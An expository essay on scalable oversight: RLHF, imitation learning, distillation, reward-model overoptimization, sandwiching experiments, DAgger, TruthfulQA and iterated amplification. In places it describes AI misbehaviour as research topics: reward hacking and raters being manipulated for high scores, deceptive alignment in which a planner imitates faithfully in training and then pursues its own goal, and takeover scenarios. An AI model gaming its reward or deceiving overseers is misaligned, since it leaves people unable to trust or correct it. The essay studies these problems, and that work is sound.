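# Training AI by imitation, question-answering and distillation to supervise tasks people cannot judge

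## Where training signals come from, and where human judgement runs out

Training improves a machine-learning model by comparing its output with something outside the model, called the training signal, such as a correct label, a person's example or a score. People can supply this signal as long as they can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard or too large for a person to judge unaided. Most proposals for it rearrange a few ordinary training methods: a model can copy what people do, give answers that people approve, perhaps with AI help, or reproduce in one quick step what a slower and better-supervised process worked out. The nine cases that follow, from a 2016 thought experiment to experiments of 2026, all try some version of these methods, and following them requires knowing how language models are normally trained.

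### From predicted text to human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it a vast amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust it to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). The training signal at this stage is whatever people happened to write. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. A model trained only to predict may well continue a question with more questions.

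A team at OpenAI turned the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a recipe that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still treats as central to the subject. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The difference between two answers' numbers represents the log odds that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of zero means a 50% chance and a difference of one means about 73%.

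Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is what the team did next with that number. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted the model towards whatever scored well. For a prompt x and an answer y, the core of the quantity to be maximised is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The subtracted term charges the model for drifting away from its starting point, and β sets the price.

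This last stage is designed to run without anyone reading the answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argued in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* that direct human scoring is impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So they fitted a reward function to people's comparisons and trained the system to maximise that instead.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the training signal was a reward model's estimate of what a few dozen labellers would like. Those labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on about 72% of the time.

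### Imitation, question-answering and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning is a case of imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour. Training usually maximises the average of log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the model assigns to the demonstrator's action a in situation s. For a language model, the action is the next piece of text. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that such a model is not generally meant to outperform its demonstrator. It can still be useful because it runs without the demonstrator and is often much faster.

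Question-answering has almost the same objective: maximise the average of log π(A | Q), where A is the approved answer to question Q. The difference is in the source of A, which need not be an answer that one person could have written. In iterated amplification, for instance, a person and several copies of the model produce A together. A judge can also score answers that the model wrote, and training then maximises the average score.

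Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, and the textbook objective is to minimise the average of KL(teacher ‖ student), a measure of mismatch explained below. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis illustrate the difference between imitation and distillation with a car at a crossroads. An imitation learner receives the expert's choice, "turn right", while a distillation student receives the teacher's whole distribution, say 80% right and 20% left. Language-model researchers use the term more loosely, and also call it distillation when a student copies text that a teacher wrote.

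Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when the two are identical, and the order matters. Suppose the teacher turns right 80% of the time and the student 99% of the time. With natural logarithms,

KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) ≈ 0.43

KL(student ‖ teacher) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.8) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.2) ≈ 0.18

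With the teacher in front, the average runs over what the teacher does, so the student's penalty is large because it has nearly stopped turning left. If it stopped completely, the penalty would be infinite. With the student in front, the average runs over the student's own choices, and the penalty for never turning left would be only 0.22. This second ordering gives a small penalty for dropping some of the teacher's habits but a large one for doing something the teacher almost never does. The drift penalty in RLHF has this form, with the model in training in front. On-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, commonly uses it too.

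### Three kinds of signal, and the trouble with proxies

All of these objectives require someone or something to provide the demonstration, the answer or the score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal could come from, for both supervised learning (from examples) and reinforcement learning (from rewards).

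| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The columns do not rank tasks by difficulty. Go is far harder than recognising a handwritten digit, yet a few lines of code can determine who won. Code can't check good driving so simply, but a passenger can judge it. No single person can take in enough of a transit system's consequences to judge whether one design is better than another. Waiting to see how the city fares would give an answer, but years too late to use for training.

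Developers instead pick something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate people into giving high ratings. This is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give a household example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A cleaning robot's success may normally track how much bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

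A small calculation shows why the failure can stay hidden until someone optimises. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) sets up a model with three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks sound on ordinary output because A beats B on both reward and quality, and C is rare. Average quality is 0.74. If a developer draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises to 0.84, since that answer is usually A. With a hundred draws, C almost always appears and is kept, so average quality falls to 0.47. The reward still rises, so a developer watching only the reward would not see the decline.

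Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the same rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. When they selected the best of n samples, the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient in the RLHF formula). The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls.

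The KL penalty should help. In the three-answer example, moving entirely to C gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.02), about 3.9, while moving entirely to A gives about 0.7, so even a tiny penalty weight makes A the better choice. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the true score at a given KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The three-answer example overstates the benefit because its bad answer is rare by construction. Exploiting a flaw that the starting model already shows often adds little KL divergence, so the penalty does little to discourage it.

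More data also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the results closely matched the predicted dependence on M. Under that formula, squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit set by data by a factor of only about 1.4. Here too, a reward model stood in for people, so the experiments did not include judges who tire or can be flattered. Extra comparisons make the proxy match the judge more closely, but they don't correct the judge's errors.

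### Scalable oversight and the sandwich test

The phrase "scalable oversight" goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with the time that good judgements take. In their example, an office-cleaning robot should do what would please a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few long inspections with many quick checks. By 2022, in Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the term meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. That problem is harder because more inspection time does not solve it.

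Supervising tasks people cannot judge is also hard to study, because if nobody can judge the answers, nobody can tell whether a supervision method has worked. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this that she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help. For example, people who speak only French might try to train a model to translate well between French and English, and bilingual speakers could then judge the translations.

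Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it performs well, and experts check the result only afterwards. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the process. The aim is a method that succeeds on the first attempt, so that people could trust it where no expert exists.

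Their own trial was simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model, which they could ask anything. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

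| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did far better than either did alone, which is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Overseers of superhuman systems would not have that help. The researchers also excluded two of the ten participants, who had outscored the model without its help and so did not fit the design.

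The confidence figures are more worrying than the accuracy figures. On MMLU, access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was still wrong 19% of the time, and the researchers knew this only because they had the answer key.

Sandwiching needs people who are better qualified than the model, and at some stage there will be none left to hire, as Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He favours planting known flaws in a model's work and counting how many the overseers catch, though he concedes that natural-looking flaws are hard to make. A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that practice would solve the underlying problem, arguing that business owners have relied for centuries on lawyers whose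 contracts they cannot fully assess, and there is still no good solution. That seems too pessimistic about the experiments, which can at least show when a method fails, but it is a fair warning against expecting an easy fix.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also raises the practical problem of what overseers should do when a system trained this way seems to be misbehaving, since it may have gone wrong or may be responding to something they missed. We can therefore ask three questions about each of the nine cases: who supplies the signal, what the trained model keeps and loses of the person or process behind it, and whether anyone could notice the loss. The last question was fairly easy to answer for InstructGPT, because the people who ranked its outputs could mostly understand them.

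## Copying a person: the copycat robot

One way to make a machine behave acceptably is to have it copy someone who already does. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind training on human preferences, examined this idea in his 2016 blog post *Against mimicry*. He imagined a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it.

The user can operate the robot arm by remote control, which gives demonstrations in the same format as the robot's own output. This avoids the problem that it is unclear what a person would do "in the situation" of a robot arm. If the user is likely to follow a sensible plan, the copycat can run a planning algorithm to help predict it, which answers the objection that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve a problem.

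The copycat's appeal is safety. If it never does anything its user wouldn't do, it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. People can follow this reasoning without studying the machine's inner workings. But it assumes that the machine can do what the user does, and Christiano thought most realistic machines couldn't in any complex setting.

### The robot that learns to fail

In his example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. We would want the robot to stack slowly, yet several natural measures of good imitation give a higher score to a robot that knocks the blocks over every time.

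Suppose the robot fails on a fraction q of its attempts and stacks slowly on the rest. If the person and the robot each make one attempt, they do the same thing only when both fail, which has probability 0.05q. This probability is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails.

KL divergence gives the same verdict. For a robot that always fails,

KL(robot ‖ human) = 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

If the robot stacks slowly even once in a thousand attempts, KL(robot ‖ human) becomes infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. KL(human ‖ robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person usually stacks fast and the robot cannot. Ordinary imitation training minimises KL(human ‖ robot), so here it gives the robot no guidance. If the robot is given a tiny fixed chance of stacking fast, this divergence becomes finite, but the only part that depends on the robot's behaviour is −0.05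 ln q, which is smallest when q is 1.

The same problem arises when a probability is small but not zero. Suppose the person stacks slowly on 0.1% of attempts and still fails on 5%. The best copy keeps this 50-to-1 ratio of failures to slow stacks, so it fails on about 98% of attempts.

Christiano also considered measuring a robot by how hard it is to tell apart from the person. An examiner who sees one attempt, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, can guess correctly whose it was 97.5% of the time with the failing robot and 100% of the time with one that always stacks slowly. This measure is a little less perverse than the others, because a robot that fails only one time in twenty does as well on it as the failing robot.

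The user wants a slow, successful stack, which the user never produces. The robot therefore cannot keep the copycat's guarantee, and trying to would be a mistake anyway. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who is more hopeful about imitation, replied in *Just Imitate Humans?* that a good enough predictor with enough data will learn everything the person does that it is able to learn. That is a fair reply when the robot has too little data, but here the robot's arm is slow, and more demonstrations won't make it faster.

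The person can also change the demonstrations. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video-game agent trained to fool a classifier that tells its play from a human's. If the human sometimes collects a star and the agent can't, the classifier may learn that any player who collects stars is human. The agent then keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score another way. Christiano suggests that the human look at what the classifier has learned and stop collecting stars. In the block-stacking example, the person would demonstrate stacking slowly. This works as long as someone can find out what the machine can't copy.

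### Small errors on a long task

Stacking blocks is a single act, but in a longer task each action affects the next situation, so a learner that makes a mistake may end up in a situation its demonstrator never faced. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Behavioural cloning, which is plain imitation from recordings, gives the learner no examples of how to recover.

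Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved earlier. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the penalty for each step is at most 1, then over T steps the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the excess.

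*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a learner that is lost from then on gets the remaining T−t+1 steps wrong. With a 1% error rate, the expected numbers of wrong steps are:

| Steps | Learner recovers at once | Learner never recovers | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
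| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

A task ten times as long produces about 70 times as many mistakes if the learner never recovers.

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first copies the expert's recordings. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

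learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the situations collected, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover from a mistake within three steps, u is about 3, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds about 3 to the cost, plus the constant. DAgger teaches the policy to recover from mistakes, so it helps only where recovery is possible. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u grows with T and the bound is quadratic again.

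Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human driver as the expert. More laps of human driving did not improve the cloned driver, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck.

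Later theory is kinder to cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, being able to question the expert gives no better guarantee than recordings alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers learners trained with the usual log-probability objective and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability 1 − δ,

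D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance (another measure of mismatch) between the learner's and the expert's complete runs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The task's length does not appear, so a longer task need not require more demonstrations. But the proof assumes that the expert's own policy is among the candidates, and the block-stacking robot's problem was that none of its options matched the person's.

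Compounding error still occurs in practice. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that most language agents, which are language models that act through tools and websites, still learn mainly by imitating expert runs. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that agents trained this way drift further from the situations they were trained on as a task goes on.

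Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used DAgger to train agents to fix real software bugs, with a larger model as the expert. At each turn, either the expert or the student was picked at random to act, and the expert was picked less often over time. The expert supplied the preferred action whichever of them acted. The figures are percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing.

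| Student | Plain imitation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 23.4 | 29.8 |

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the expert's in situations the student had reached by itself. Under plain imitation, the KL divergence fell to about 0.10 and then rose again to 0.126 as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The gain is modest, and DAgger requires an expert who can name the right action in any situation the student reaches, but such an expert may not exist for tasks that people cannot judge.

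Zhang and colleagues did without one. Their agents tried alternative actions at points along an expert's run and learned from what happened next, such as the error message after entering an invalid date. This beat plain imitation across eight environments. An agent trained this way learns the consequences of its mistakes, but not which consequences people would mind.

### Copying what people get wrong

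A model can also go wrong by copying people too well. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished two reasons why language models state falsehoods. One is that the model has not learned a task properly, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. Better training should fix this. The other is that people often write certain falsehoods, and a model that predicts their text well will repeat them. Lin and colleagues called these errors "imitative falsehoods" and expected them to become more common as models improved at prediction.

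TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly. For 437 of them, the researchers tried candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and threw out most of those it answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. Because they deliberately selected questions that were hard for GPT-3, its scores do not measure its everyday accuracy.

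The best model, GPT-3 with an instruction to be truthful, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. The human baseline was one graduate student with web access, who answered 250 of the questions and gave true answers to 94% of them. Answers like "No comment" counted as true, which raised the model's score. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the student's.

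Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a model from the same family with 125 million. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years' bad luck. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions written in the same form, which suggests that the misconceptions, rather than the phrasing, made them less truthful.

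These results are out of date. The benchmark's creators revisited it in January 2025, in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, and the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Larger models no longer did worse, even when trained only to predict text. Models with further training did considerably better than text predictors of similar general ability, which supports Lin and colleagues' original advice to train models to do something other than imitate text from the web.

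The multiple-choice version also had a flaw. Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. The creators responded with a two-option version and found that models scored similarly on both, so earlier models had probably not exploited the flaw much. The new version has a similar flaw, so a high score today is weak evidence of honesty. *judging by the cover* describes a basic statistical model that separates the new version's true answers from its false ones using six surface features, such as word count and whether the answer opens with a negation.

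### Whether a good copy would be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a good imitator of a person would probably not cause a catastrophe. They observe that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of anyone, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

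Most of the paper answers six objections. Three of them assume that predicting people takes some planning, so a capable imitator may contain a planner with its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, suggested in 2008 that the part of a predictor that decides what to think about might seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in this part's experience, its choices have only ever affected the computation around it. The hypothesis that its choices affect only that computation is simpler than the hypothesis that they can also affect the Earth, and explains its experience just as well. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must be able to do such reasoning. Cohen and Hutter answer that even if this is true, an imitator can work out which emails would get a factory built without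 sending them.

The remaining planner objection adapts a 2019 argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about "deceptive alignment". A planner inside the network might imitate people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its own goal once people start using the system. Cohen and Hutter see no reason for such a planner to believe that the world continues after the next adjustment to the network. They add that its only useful job during training would be to approve the work of whatever part does the imitating. They consider that job so trivial that training should replace the planner with something simpler, but concede that this last point depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

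In the other three objections, the predictor settles on a wrong explanation of its data. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a text predictor that takes itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligent AI and plays the part. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author could not write a working plan to conquer the world, so an imitation of that author couldn't either. Christiano raised the stranger possibility that a predictor attributes its data to distant intelligent beings who plan to insert harmful "predictions" at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler hypothesis produces the same data without the beings.

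David Krueger, an AI researcher, observed that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that people do nothing that resembles taking over the world just to make sure of a goal, and that a system clever enough to do that could tell the two rules apart. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called an earlier version of this reply "a very good argument" but was not sure it settled the matter. A neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, with a dangerous period in between. This seems to me the best objection, because Cohen's reply relies on an idealised learner that weighs every hypothesis properly. Still, a half-trained model that sees only recordings has little chance to act.

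One weakness of the opening argument is that nobody has had the means to take control of humanity, so the fact that nobody has done it is little evidence of what people would do if they could. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen hoped to stop anyone from building more dangerous AI by running many imitations much faster than people think. Such a team would have powers its demonstrators never had. His design includes a safeguard for unfamiliar situations. At each step, the system estimates how much it would learn from seeing the humans' choice, and it lets them choose if the estimate exceeds a set amount.

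Another commenter doubted that safe imitation could arrive before a dangerous system. Copying people accurately enough to be safe might take more data and computing power, because a dangerous system could ignore most details of human psychology. Cohen replied that any system trying to take over the world would also have to model how people think strategically. Christiano, in *How common is imitation?*, worried less that imitation would become dangerous than that it would stop working and developers would replace or supplement it.

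Developers have since supplemented imitation with reinforcement learning. In InstructGPT, for example, only a penalty on KL divergence keeps the model near the imitator it started from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard. If a person would never take some action, an imitator that is unsure what the person would do in a new situation might still give it a 1% chance. A system that always takes the action then has a KL divergence of ln 100, about 4.6, from the imitator, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for that. The system's divergence from the person would be infinite, because the person would never take the action.

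Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person assigns to it. They sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do." With suitable settings, the rule constrains the system at least as tightly as the person's own behaviour would. Sometimes no course of action meets this constraint, and the system has to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's case is persuasive for faithful copies of ordinary people in familiar situations, but it offers little reassurance about today's leading models, because they are not pure imitators.

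### From copying to approval

Christiano saw two ways to fix the copycat robot. One is to have it imitate a person who is working with AI help, so that the demonstrations can go beyond what the person could do alone. The other is to have a rater score how well each action achieves what the person intended, instead of rewarding the robot for resembling the person. A rater would score a slow, successful stack high and a collapse low, so the robot would learn to stack.

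*Approval directed agents* develops the second repair. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh rarely has to rate anything in practice, the imagined deliberation can last hours, draw on assistants, computers or hindsight, and cover small decisions that no one would have time to check. But Arthur only does what looks good to both of them. In chess, he would play the move Hugh thinks best, even if he could see a better one himself.

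Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating is slightly above 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

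Christiano expected this kind of agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work but would not work against Hugh, as a system with the wrong goal might. This is less reassuring when Hugh cannot understand the actions, because Arthur, like a system optimised against a reward model, may find ones that Hugh wrongly approves of. To prevent this, Christiano proposed that Hugh's approval should also govern Arthur's internal steps, including the decision to look for errors in Hugh's judgement. He was unsure whether anyone could build a capable agent that way, or whether its overseer would need to be extremely powerful. He hoped to start with a weak agent and an ordinary human overseer and strengthen them together, with Arthur advising Hugh on how to judge Arthur's more capable successor.

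## Iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks

In 2016, Christiano turned this idea into a concrete proposal called ALBA. Copies of a weak agent work together slowly on a problem, and training then produces a single fast agent that does roughly what the group did. Copies of the new agent form the next group, and the cycle repeats. Two years later, Christiano and colleagues tested a simpler version on small computing problems and called it iterated amplification. Amplification means letting a person, or a model standing in for one, use copies of an AI system so that together they do better than either alone.

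The method is meant for tasks too big for one person to do or judge. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) gives the example of defending a large computer network. Nobody can check its every detail, but a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and combinations of the two. A person can also do the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can do both, and the 2018 experiments did not test whether they can split up real tasks.

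### How the algorithm works

The algorithm starts with an expert, H, and an agent, X, the model being trained. Amplify^H(X) denotes H and several copies of X working together on one question. H asks X a sub-question, reads the answer, chooses the next sub-question, and finally answers the original question. X then trains on that answer as it would on one from H alone.

Asking H for every training example would cost too much, so a second model, H', learns to predict H's decisions. H' should need far fewer examples than X, because it only has to learn how to split a question and combine the results. Four processes run at the same time:

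1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system stores each transcript: the question Q, the sub-questions and X's answers to them, and H's final answer A.
2. H' trains on these transcripts to predict H's sub-questions and final answers.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system records only the pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning, so that it gives A when asked Q.

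The first process has to continue throughout training because H' must predict how H would respond to X's sub-answers, which change as X improves. DAgger was designed to handle this kind of distribution shift, and it similarly keeps asking the expert about the situations that arise as the learner changes.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help from X. X learns those answers. H can then use them, by asking X, to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, Amplify^H(X) stays slightly more capable than X throughout training.

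The overview *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) explains that a round is worthwhile only if amplification adds more to the system's ability than distillation loses. Christiano and colleagues point out that the gain can be small, since ten copies of X would provide a useful training signal even if together they did only 10% better than one. They also expect copies of X to be easier to organise than people, because the copies have no office politics and can work one after another.

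### One question from start to finish

In one of the five tasks, X receives a permutation σ, which is a rule that sends each item in a set to another item or to itself. The question is where item x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). H splits the question by halving k:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose σ moves eight items around the cycle 1 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 2 → 7 → 4 → 6 → 1, and the question is σ¹³(1). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H proceeds as follows:

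1. H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 4.
2. H asks X for σ⁶(4), and X answers 2.
3. H looks up σ(2), which is 7.
4. H answers 7.

The third step is a "primitive question", which the system answers correctly from the data without consulting X. Unlike X, H never sees the whole permutation, so primitive questions are H's only direct source of facts about σ.

The pair "σ¹³(1)" and "7" now goes into X's training data along with the permutation, but the sub-questions do not. Training then makes X more likely to answer 7. Because training uses many random permutations, X cannot memorise the answers and has to learn some general way of computing them. Once X can answer σ¹³ directly, H can use X to work out σ²⁶ and σ²⁷.

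Without X, H would need 13 look-ups to answer this question and 63 for σ⁶³. With X's help, it never asks more than three questions. Powers 2 and 3 need only look-ups. Powers 4 to 7 also need X to be able to answer questions about powers 2 and 3. The pattern continues up to powers 32 to 63, for five levels in all.

This procedure does not check X's sub-answers. If X had wrongly answered 3 at the first step, H would have asked for σ⁶(3), received 1, looked up σ(1) and answered 5. X would then have trained on a wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. At each level, X was less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system at the next level was slightly less accurate still, because it needed several correct answers from X.

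### Results on the five tasks

A short program acted as H in all five tasks, so no person took part. The last column shows how many times the researchers consulted this program.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | Take half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Find the two inputs, then look up the result | 6,000 |
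| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label does this point's group have? | Find a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, then ask the distance from there | 24,000 |

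The researchers also trained a model on the correct answers by supervised learning. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, and was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning. This was a success, because the aim was to match supervised learning with less information.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to H for any task. This reduction in expert effort would matter a great deal if H were a person. But the tasks had very simple rules for splitting a question, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples.

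Amplification also needed about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X and H'. X trained on each answer about 10 times before the system discarded it, so producing an answer took about as much computation as learning from it. The researchers generated answers on a separate machine while X was training, so the extra work did not lengthen the runs. Christiano cares about the extra computation because developers may abandon a safe method that is much slower than an unsafe one. In a 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

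In the shortest-path task, H can ask X the original question rather than a smaller one. To find the first step from x to y, H asks X for that step, then gets a second suggestion by either asking X again or picking a random neighbour of x. If both suggestions are possible first steps, H asks X for the remaining distance from each and keeps the closer one. X therefore learns from a slightly improved version of its own guess, and the random neighbours can introduce better routes that X would not have suggested.

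Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments simplified the problem. Real questions may not split as neatly as these, and a model may struggle to learn a person's messier way of splitting them. The researchers chose tasks that a computer can solve so that they could check the results, whereas the method is meant for tasks where no such check exists. They trained X to copy answers, but expected that many real applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training X to maximise it.

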